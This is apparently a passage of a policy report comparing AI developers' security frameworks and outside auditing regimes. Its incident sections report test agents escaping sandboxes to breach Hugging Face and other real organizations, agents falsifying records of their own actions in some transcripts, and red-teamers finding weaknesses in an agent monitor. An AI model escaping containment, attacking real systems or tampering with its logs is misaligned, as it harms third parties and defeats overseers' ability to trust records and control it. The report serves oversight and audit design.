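### Developers' own standards

#### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, patterned its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) commits the company to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Most of the protections the policy names concern misuse by customers. For security, the company promises "a number of noteworthy security controls", a phrase that on its own gives a checker little to verify.

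Anthropic published a more useful document earlier, in October 2024, listing 17 security controls that it planned for ASL-3. One control gives staff only temporary access to model weights and requires a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. A checker could draw 59 grants of access from the log and check that each met all three requirements. Another control is to plant fake model weights that no honest employee has a reason to open. But Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, so a missing control would not breach the policy.

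The shared number makes it easy to confuse Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard with RAND's level 3, which should stop insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats ASL-3 had to withstand. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. A system could therefore have met ASL-3 without meeting RAND's level 3.

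The current policy recommends security "roughly in line" with RAND's level 4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful ones stopped to improve theirs. That may be right, but the mention of "RAND SL4" in the policy is not a claim that Anthropic has reached that level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's commitment for automated research is to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

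Anthropic publishes that roadmap with target dates and grades its own progress. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026, it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of another goal, a prototype of its main work under extreme security. In the same entry, the company said it had not focused on physical security to match. GAO might have rated this "partially addressed" under its scoring of laboratory perimeters.

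Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the shortfall beside the grade, but it sets the goals, does the work and grades the result itself. It also redacts parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) acknowledges that many such details are rightly confidential, so fuller publication would not solve the problem.

#### OpenAI

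Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. For hacking, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

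OpenAI's April 2025 framework described security controls in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. The company said the same day that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

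In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian law and the European code described below. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, so a checker has to read both.

#### Google DeepMind

The version of Google DeepMind's framework that researchers scored in 2025 links capability thresholds to RAND's security levels and gives reasons for each link. A checker can therefore look up RAND's controls for each level. But the framework "recommended" stronger security where a standard would require it. It also has the limits of RAND's list, which RAND never meant as a pass-or-fail test.

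### The European code and general certificates

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission in 2025. Its security section calls for each developer to set a goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. An appendix lists measures for meeting the goal, such as encrypting unreleased weights and restricting access to them, but a developer may use others that achieve the same objectives. Like the "equivalent or greater" clause in the select agent rules, this allows for unusual sites but requires someone to judge whether the substitute is adequate.

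Two older schemes cover information security at any kind of company. SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, is a report in which an accounting firm compares a company's controls with set criteria. A Type 1 report covers how the company designed its controls and whether they were in place on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. ISO 27001, an international standard, is mainly about management. It requires a company to assess its risks, choose controls, assign responsibility and correct problems. The 2022 edition lists 93 reference controls, and a company can leave some out if it explains why.

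A Type 2 report comes closest to showing that a control keeps working between visits, but the company decides which system the report covers. If the company chooses the service that customers pay for, the auditor may never look at the computers where researchers test unreleased models. A reader should read the description of the system before the auditor's opinion.

Sample size also matters. Suppose the auditor checks 25 randomly chosen staff departures and finds that the company removed everyone's access on time. By the sampling formula for laboratory records, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the company was late in fewer than about 11% of cases. That may be good enough for most office systems, but one former employee with a working login to the model weights could be enough for a theft.

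Companies also use the names of security standards loosely. Anthropic's 2024 list promised an approach "aligned with" ISO 27001. That wording describes an intention, whereas certification requires an outside body to examine the company, check it yearly and repeat the full assessment every three years.

The table compares the lists by what a good result would establish.

| List | Who wrote it | How specific it is | What it covers | What a good result answers |
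|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | RAND researchers and a security company's chief executive | Named controls, with few measurable limits | Theft of weights | Whether the developer plans the controls; nobody issues a pass |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | General in the policy, detailed in a non-binding list | Theft, misuse and sabotage | Whether Anthropic followed its own procedures |
| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | OpenAI | Detailed for High, thin for Critical | Theft and misuse | Whether controls are planned, and more if an outside auditor tests them |
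| Google DeepMind's framework | Google DeepMind | A RAND level for each threshold | Theft and misuse | Whether controls are planned |
| European code, security part | Independent experts | Objectives and measures, with substitutes allowed | Unreleased weights and insiders | Whether controls are planned, unless someone tests them |
| SOC 2, Type 1 | US accountants' institute | Set criteria; the company chooses the controls | The system the company describes | Whether controls are planned and present on one date |
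| SOC 2, Type 2 | US accountants' institute | As for Type 1 | The system the company describes | Whether the sampled controls kept working over the period |
| ISO 27001 | International standards bodies | 93 reference controls, with exclusions allowed | The part of the company named on the certificate | Whether controls are planned and managed, and present where the auditor looked |

### Scoring the documents

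In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores was one of seven values from 0% to 100%, and came with a reason and the relevant quotations. One researcher scored three of the four subject areas and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

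The scoring rewards firm promises, so "we will" earns more than "we may consider". The median developer scored 18% overall. Anthropic came first with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. These percentages compare developers with an ideal that none has met, and a score of 34% does not mean two thirds of a company's controls are missing.

In the study, "containment" means measures against the theft or escape of a model. Amazon scored highest for describing these measures, at 74%, with nearly three pages that name particular encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and Naver and xAI 0%. In its framework, xAI stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

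The study separately scored whether each framework explained what its security had to achieve. Meta earned 75% and OpenAI only 10%, although OpenAI had scored higher on the security measures themselves. Meta's framework, for example, limited access to a model at the critical level to a small number of experts, but gave little detail on how the company would enforce this. OpenAI's described many controls without specifying how much security would be enough. A checker needs both, because the task is to test whether specific controls achieve a stated goal.

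Promises of outside verification were weak. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, at 25% each, for having a third party confirm that their containment was sufficient. Anthropic's framework mentioned planned independent audits but did not require them. OpenAI's required independent security audits for High models but gave no details for Critical ones.

Scores for outside audits of any kind were higher, at 90% for G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and 75% for Anthropic. But Anthropic's yearly outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company wrote a security report on time without testing the security itself. The current policy keeps this limit.

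G42's score needs a caveat because the researchers who assigned it work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write its framework. They disclose this in footnotes and publish their reasons and quotations, so readers can recheck the scores. G42 did commit to annual external audits, a stronger promise than most of its competitors made.

Other organizations rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the project AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch also counted things outside the frameworks, such as published safety research.

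#### Promises, not practice

The study states that it scored what companies had written. A company with strong security and a short document would therefore score badly, while one that ignored its own detailed document would score well. As an example of a broken promise, the study cites xAI, which had committed to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them.

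The scoring scale awards 50% for "evidence of partial implementation", although a framework can show only that the company wrote about a control. The study also did not judge quality, so a promise to hire an auditor would earn points even if the auditor lacked the necessary skills.

The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026 and had amended four more times by July. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework they scored. The figures for both companies therefore reflect their policies in 2025, and anyone using them would first need to check the study's quotations against the current text.

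### Defence contractors that scored themselves

RAND's level 3 calls for the controls in NIST SP 800-171, a US list of 110 security requirements for companies that handle sensitive government information. Defence contractors have had to score themselves against this list since late 2020, so their experience suggests how reliable self-scoring by AI developers might be.

A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on the requirement's importance. The lowest possible score is −203. In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142, according to a US Department of Justice announcement of March 2025. The company did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million to settle the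 case.

Of a possible 313 points, the company had deducted six from its own score and the consultant deducted 252. Some controls may have lapsed in the 18 months between the two assessments, but lapses could hardly explain a gap of 246 points. The consultant's score also gave the company a second record of the kind that the study of laboratories' internal inspections lacked. The company had been told by July 2022 that its published score was wrong.

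A fraud case against one company does not show how much a typical contractor overrates itself. But in 2019, before the scoring began, the Defense Department's Inspector General reported more broadly that contractors did not consistently put in place the controls their contracts required.

The Defense Department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which adds outside assessment. It began to appear in contracts in November 2025. In the first year, most contractors could still assess themselves. Under the published schedule, many contractors that handle sensitive information need an outside assessor from November 2026, and government staff assess those at the highest level. A certificate lasts three years, and a senior company official must confirm each year that the company still complies.

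RAND's level 3 also refers to the controls at CMMC's highest level. A defence contractor cannot certify itself at that level, but an AI developer can say it has the same controls without anyone checking that it does.

### Isolation that failed in 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's own staff had detected and contained the intrusion. The following week, OpenAI said it had traced the agent to its own models, which it had been testing internally for hacking ability. These included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Astra was not involved.

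OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, because a test cannot measure abilities that a model refuses to use. This is a legitimate way to run such a test, but it removes one safeguard. OpenAI therefore depended more on isolation to keep the models away from real targets, and the isolation failed. Monitoring could have served as a second barrier, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that it had never been monitoring the model that escaped.

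An outsider brought the problem to light, as at Texas A&M. The university's officials had known about the infection and kept silent, whereas OpenAI had not yet traced the break-in to its own test when Hugging Face announced it. If an auditor had asked on the first day of the test whether the models were isolated, an OpenAI employee could have said yes in good faith.

Anthropic itself disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three of its models had breached three real organizations during tests dating back to April. The company had misconfigured the tests, so the models could reach systems that should have been off limits. Software that one of the models had published ran on 15 systems. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest test and about two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, which may have led developers to re-examine old tests. Axios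 reported in August that models from other leading developers had also escaped safeguards and sandboxes during testing.

The control lists would have done little to catch these faults. A certificate for a company's commercial service does not have to cover its test systems, RAND's levels address theft, and a high score for describing security does not show whether a particular sandbox was closed on a particular day. A checker could have found the missing monitoring at OpenAI by asking to see the monitoring records for one test. Catching the misconfigured tests at Anthropic would have required trying out the sandbox. Before each test, someone could have set up a harmless outside address and confirmed that it could not be reached from inside.

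Checking only a sample would be risky. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and 1% of the sandboxes are open, an auditor who checks 59 at random has only about a 45% chance of finding an open one. But because sandboxes are software, unlike a laboratory's locks and freezers, a program can check all 1,000 before the tests start. The auditor could then check that the program works, for instance by opening one sandbox on purpose to see whether the program blocks the test.

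OpenAI has since announced new controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* lists sandboxes for risky work, isolated networks and continuous security testing. The Next Web adds that OpenAI now requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing. These are again the company's own statements. The extra computing gives staff a reason to switch the monitoring off when a deadline is close, so a checker should ask for a list of all training runs since the rule took effect and the monitoring record for each one.

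## Auditing an AI developer's security claims

OpenAI's own statements are so far the only evidence of the controls it announced after the Hugging Face break-in. Checking those controls requires access to the company's records, systems and staff, which an outsider can get only through a legal power or with the company's consent.

### Who can demand to look

The table lists the main laws and two Californian bills.

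| Measure | Who can obtain documents or access | Duty to have an outside audit | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, with access that can extend to source code | No general duty | Duties since August 2025; the Commission's powers since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
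| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor that the developer commissions | Yearly, for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Audits from 1 January 2028 | See the act |
| California SB 53 | A state office receives incident reports and risk summaries; the attorney general can sue | None, but developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
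| New York RAISE Act | A state office receives incident reports; the attorney general can sue | None | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 813 (bill) | Private bodies approved by the state would certify developers that apply | None; certification would be voluntary | Not law at the end of 2025 | None in force |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | No new access; AI auditors would have to register with the state | None | Not law at the end of 2025 | None in force |

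The Commission has the widest powers. If a developer's documents do not settle a question, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The act also requires developers of the most capable models to protect them against theft and attack, so the Commission can ask how a company secures its weights. But the rules on general-purpose models do not let officials enter a data centre unannounced, the way FSAP's inspectors can enter a laboratory.

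Illinois is the only one of these jurisdictions to require a regular outside audit. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the governor signed the act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and developers will have to publish summaries of the audit results. The act calls for compliance audits, so their value for security will depend on what the auditor measures compliance against. If that is mainly the developer's own policy, a developer with a vague policy will pass easily.

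The California and New York laws rely on disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how it secures unreleased weights. A false statement can lead to a lawsuit, which gives the company a reason to be accurate, but nobody has to check the statement beforehand.

State laws may also change. Mondaq's *New Executive AI Order Mandates Minimally Burdensome Approach By States* (2025) describes a December 2025 federal order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An auditor who plans to rely on a state law or either California bill should first check its current status.

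Investigators can already compel documents without an audit law. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the leading AI companies, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face incident among 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a defendant to hand over internal records. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for routine checks because it usually follows a suspected failure and covers only the matters in dispute.

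### What developers have promised, and what has followed

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports, each company promised to control and monitor its models and to set up an internal team to check those controls. Each also promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them and an independent board committee oversee the work.

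The accord creates no legal duty. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both keep their promise while their auditors test different things. The subjects it lists concern what models might do, such as hacking or helping someone make a chemical weapon. An audit could therefore satisfy the accord without examining whether a thief could copy a model's weights.

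CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies and the White House set deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. None of these deadlines had passed in early December, so there were no results from the accord to judge yet.

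Anthropic and OpenAI made a more specific promise in September. Both said they would host embedded evaluators, meaning outside researchers who work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. The table shows the arrangements they had announced by early December.

| Evaluator and host | Announced terms | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic pays; details of access and reporting were still open in October | Safety practices |
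| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with employee-level access | AI risks |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, on agreed terms of access | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models undermine oversight, and whether anyone would detect it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
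| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | What happens inside models during training |

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and the risks they pose. The other three evaluators at OpenAI are research organizations that study how models behave or how they work internally.

These pilots are progress, because until recently third parties mostly tested finished models from the outside. But none of the four at OpenAI audits whether staff or hackers could steal the weights. METR's assessment of monitoring is the most relevant to the failures of 2026, because OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped its sandbox.

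The pilots also give less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's team may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with others, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

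The limit on interviews matters for security because a manager can explain how access to the model weights is supposed to work, but a night-shift engineer is more likely to know about the exceptions. If the developer chooses both interviewees, the auditor should report that.

#### Who decides what the public reads

An evaluator with good access may still be unable to publish what it learned. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks in October 2026 in which, according to unnamed sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought strict control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose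 major redactions.

Apollo's terms, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, handle the problem fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the gap affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, which lets readers tell whether Apollo found nothing or could not publish what it found.

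### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in how long the auditors stay, what they can see, and what they have to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors take on trust | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its ordinary interface; some internal documents; interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines | Most of what the company states | Glaring gaps and basic failures |
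| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the system's internals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs |
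| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above, with tamper-evident logs, short-notice site inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to deceive them | Deliberate deception, even by a well-funded company |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers because auditors can already perform it, and early pilots have taken place. It provides some evidence beyond a company's own claims at a modest price, which the paper very roughly estimates at $300,000 to $600,000. In financial auditing, such a brief engagement might not count as an audit.

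AAL-2 is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced companies, where a mistaken conclusion could do more harm. The paper gives the example of companies that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In an AAL-2 audit, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. Such an audit might cost $1 million or more. In January 2026 the paper projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in ways to protect trade secrets and standardize methods.

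The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet feasible. The paper said AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

Anyone who wants a developer's claim about the security of its model weights checked should ask for an audit at AAL-2 or higher. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly sends questions to a model and studies its answers, which cannot reveal who has permission to copy the weights. Key staff may explain the company's governance in interviews, but any conclusion about theft would still rest almost entirely on the company's own statements. The auditor gets samples of logs, records of decisions, and interviews across departments, including security, only from AAL-2 upward.

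Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to assess the whole organization, including systems it has not released. They warn against judging a company by the part that is easiest to examine, because its public service, for example, may be well protected while its training systems or stored weights are exposed.

Several of the paper's 47 co-authors work for organizations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they may gain if audits become common. Their cost and feasibility estimates therefore deserve close scrutiny, but readers can check the distinctions between the levels against any audit's terms.

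### The developers' view and secure access

Developers generally present outside assessment as a supplement to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, described three uses for it in an August 2025 technical report. Outsiders can confirm that a developer's tests are sound, test its safety claims with their own methods, or supply skills and capacity that the developer lacks.

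This summary comes from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank. All three functions can be useful, and the second allows an outsider to disagree. But they concern evaluating models more than securing the company, and in all three the developer's internal process is the main one. An audit for the public or a regulator does not give the internal process this priority, because that process is part of what it has to check.

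Hurel and colleagues then take up the developers' main worry, that outside access creates new security risks. They drew on three workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations, involving 39 experts in all. The report distinguishes six types of access, ranging from asking a model questions to working with its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. For each type it rates seven risks:

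- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from its outputs
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- compromise of an evaluator's login
- access that continues after the work has ended

The ratings give the developer and the evaluator something specific to negotiate. If a developer refuses all access "for security reasons", the evaluator can ask which of the seven risks applies to reading an approval log on a company laptop. The report's remedies follow ordinary security principles, such as giving each person only the access the task needs and ending that access on a fixed date. The report assigns each remedy to the developer, the evaluator or both.

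The severity ratings are the experts' judgements, not measured rates of theft or leakage. Google provided funding for the project. The report does not cover access by government regulators, so it does not settle how much the European Commission should see.

Evaluators need protection too, because a developer that sees the test questions could prepare its model for them. MINT Lab describes a Google DeepMind pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, according to the company's researchers. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system meant to protect both the developer and the evaluator, but only on small models outside normal use.

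### What outsiders have actually been shown

The best-documented review followed the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, worked at OpenAI for six days. They published their findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

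OpenAI first invited them for two days. After they questioned how it had assembled the data, it invited them back for two more days. They pointed out that the data was incomplete and received a fuller set on a third visit. By the end, they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the AI agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

The extra visits allowed the reviewers to correct a mistake. They had thought a word that appeared throughout the messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

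The reviewers could establish a good deal about the agents' behaviour, including that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. But OpenAI decided which dates and questions the review would cover, and excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure, its investigation and its planned repairs. The review is therefore evidence of how the agents behaved in July, but not outside confirmation that OpenAI's new controls work.

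OpenAI could also redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the review. It limited the raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, and the reviewers paraphrased others. The reviewers stated at the top of the report that no redaction had removed anything important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust them on that, but having the statement is more useful than not having it.

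Anyone who audits an AI developer through its logs should be concerned that agents successfully falsified some record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, though always on a small scale. Unlike a laboratory's pathogens, which cannot edit the inventory, a model under test may be able to alter the records of the test. The auditor has to ask whether it can, and prefer records that it cannot reach.

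OpenAI also hired outside advisers. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that they included the security company CrowdStrike, which helped validate key findings. Until an adviser's own report is public, readers learn of the validation only from OpenAI, which paid for it.

METR has since argued for much wider access in such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants investigators to have, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour.

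Other reviews come closer to testing controls. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, and METR reported in October 2026 that they had found several new weaknesses. METR had published an account of a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. These are functional tests, like opening an alarmed door to check that the alarm sounds, and they produced evidence that a policy document can't provide. But they tested the monitoring of AI agents, and a developer could fix every weakness they found without changing who can copy the model weights.

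Outsiders have also publicly rejected a developer's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on AI models automating research. METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that this section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic invited METR to review its August report as well. This is evidence that voluntary reviews can criticize the host, though one case does not prove that reviewers are always free to do so.

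### Objections to outside audits

#### Auditors depend on the companies they examine

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

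Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, because an auditor who works by the developer's consent can still lose access. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face review, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Its reviewers wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their choices in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

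Brundage and colleagues therefore think that making the fee independent of the result is not enough. They recommend public registers of conflicts, waiting periods before people move between auditor and developer, and a limit on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. The usual limit in other industries is 10% or 15%, which may be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. They also want research into ways to pay auditors other than through the audited company.

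Having a regulator or common fund assign the auditor would do the most to protect the auditor's independence, because the developer could not choose a friendly auditor or drop a critical one. Illinois leaves developers to commission their own audits. Until that changes, readers should check whether the auditor discloses its fee, any other business with the developer, and any right the developer has to approve the text. They should give less weight to a favourable conclusion from an auditor who discloses none of these.

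#### Too few people can do the work

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would leave some unread. Krell's company sells security services, but the Hugging Face review supports his point. Three people wrote that review, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they described as often unreliable.

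The science of evaluating AI is also immature. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems grow more complex.

That objection is serious for a broad verdict on whether a model is safe, but less so for an audit of who can copy a file. Penetration testers, who break into systems with permission to find weaknesses, and information-security auditors have examined permissions and logs for decades. A lead auditor could hire them for this part and use the scarce AI specialists to decide which models and systems matter. A small team can also narrow its claim, since six people who cannot audit the whole company in four months may well be able to test one control thoroughly.

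#### Auditors could become a route for theft

Each outsider with access to a model adds a login and a laptop that someone could steal, and may later work for a competitor. Outside testing has also gone wrong in ways that didn't involve theft. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended limits of tests at two external testing partners.

The risk depends on what the auditor receives. A team that studies a model's internals may need something close to the weights, and the developer can reasonably insist that the team work on site, on company equipment, with every action logged. An auditor who checks protection against theft needs only the access rules, the approval records and a test with a harmless file, not the weights, and can examine these without taking copies away.

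Developers have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring those teams from working for another developer at the same time. An observer could discourage staff from speaking openly, so the observer should leave during interviews, but can reasonably sit beside an auditor who is handling secret material. Barring teams from working for another developer protects secrets but keeps scarce experts from other companies.

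#### Lists and results go out of date

A developer can change its storage systems, permissions and models within days, so a control list that takes a year to agree on may describe systems that no longer exist. An audit finding can also be out of date before anyone publishes it.

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors might examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, return after a new release or an incident, and leave fast-changing settings to automatic monitoring. Each conclusion would state the conditions it depends on and lapse if any of them changed. This works well for software controls, but the monitor itself also needs auditing, because a monitor that someone has switched off will report no changes.

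The list lasts longer if it states each result separately from its test. A requirement such as "One person cannot copy the weights" will probably remain sensible for years, but the method for testing it may need revision every few months.

### One claim, checked four ways

In this invented example, a developer claims that "no single employee can copy the model weights". It says a second person must approve any transfer of weights before the system carries it out. The weights of its three most capable models are in 24 storage systems, and staff made 1,200 transfers in the past year.

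The auditor and the developer first have to agree on what the claim means. "Employee" should include contractors, administrators and AI agents that work with a staff member's permissions. "Copy" should include copying only part of the weights. The definition of "the model weights" should list the models covered, including unreleased versions. If the developer accepts only a narrower meaning, the auditor should state that meaning in the conclusion.

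The table gives the plan for the audit.

| Question | Evidence to request | Sample | Substitute if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the control planned? | The access policy, the list of roles and permissions, the list of storage systems and every approved exception | None; read everything | Reading on site without taking copies |
| Is it present? | The live settings of each storage system | All 24 | A shared screen, with the auditor choosing the order |
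| Does it work? | Test transfers of a harmless file under the same rules | Every staff role on every system, plus 14 requests to human approvers | A test by a security firm that the auditor accepts, with the full results |
| Does it keep working? | The year's transfer log, staff records and the history of changes to the rule | All 1,200 transfers by computer, and 59 at random by hand | The developer runs the auditor's program on site and replaces names with codes |

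#### Planned

The auditor reads all the documents because a sample could miss an exemption, and one exemption would make the claim false. The documents should state who can request a transfer, who can approve it, and who can change the rule, and no one person should hold all three powers. They should also state what happens in an emergency. The auditor should ask who reviews exceptions and when each one ends.

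A suitable conclusion would be, "The developer's written rules require two people for every transfer of the three models' weights. We found no exempt role. We have not yet checked whether the rules are in force."

#### Present

With only 24 systems, the auditor checks them all, since a random half would miss a single faulty one 50% of the time.

The developer supplies the list of systems, so the auditor also needs a record that another department made for a different purpose, such as storage invoices or accounts of the company's computer use. Any system that appears in that record but not on the list needs an explanation. If the developer withholds these records, the auditor must limit the conclusion to the listed systems.

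The auditor could then write, "On 3 March, the two-person rule was switched on in all 24 storage systems that the developer listed. Purchasing records showed no others. We cannot rule out copies that are missing from both the developer's list and the purchasing records."

#### Working

The test uses a worthless file stored under the same rules as the weights, so nothing is lost if the control fails. One senior person on each side knows about the test and can stop it. For each staff role on each system, the auditor requests a transfer of the file without a second approval and records whether the system refuses and whether the security team receives an alert. Five roles and 24 systems require 120 attempts, which a program can run in an afternoon.

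The second approver is a person and may not treat identical requests the same way, as software usually does. The auditor therefore submits 14 requests for the harmless file without the required reason. If approvers accept 20% of such requests, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 14 will get through. An approver who agrees to everything leaves the decision with one employee, even though the log shows two names.

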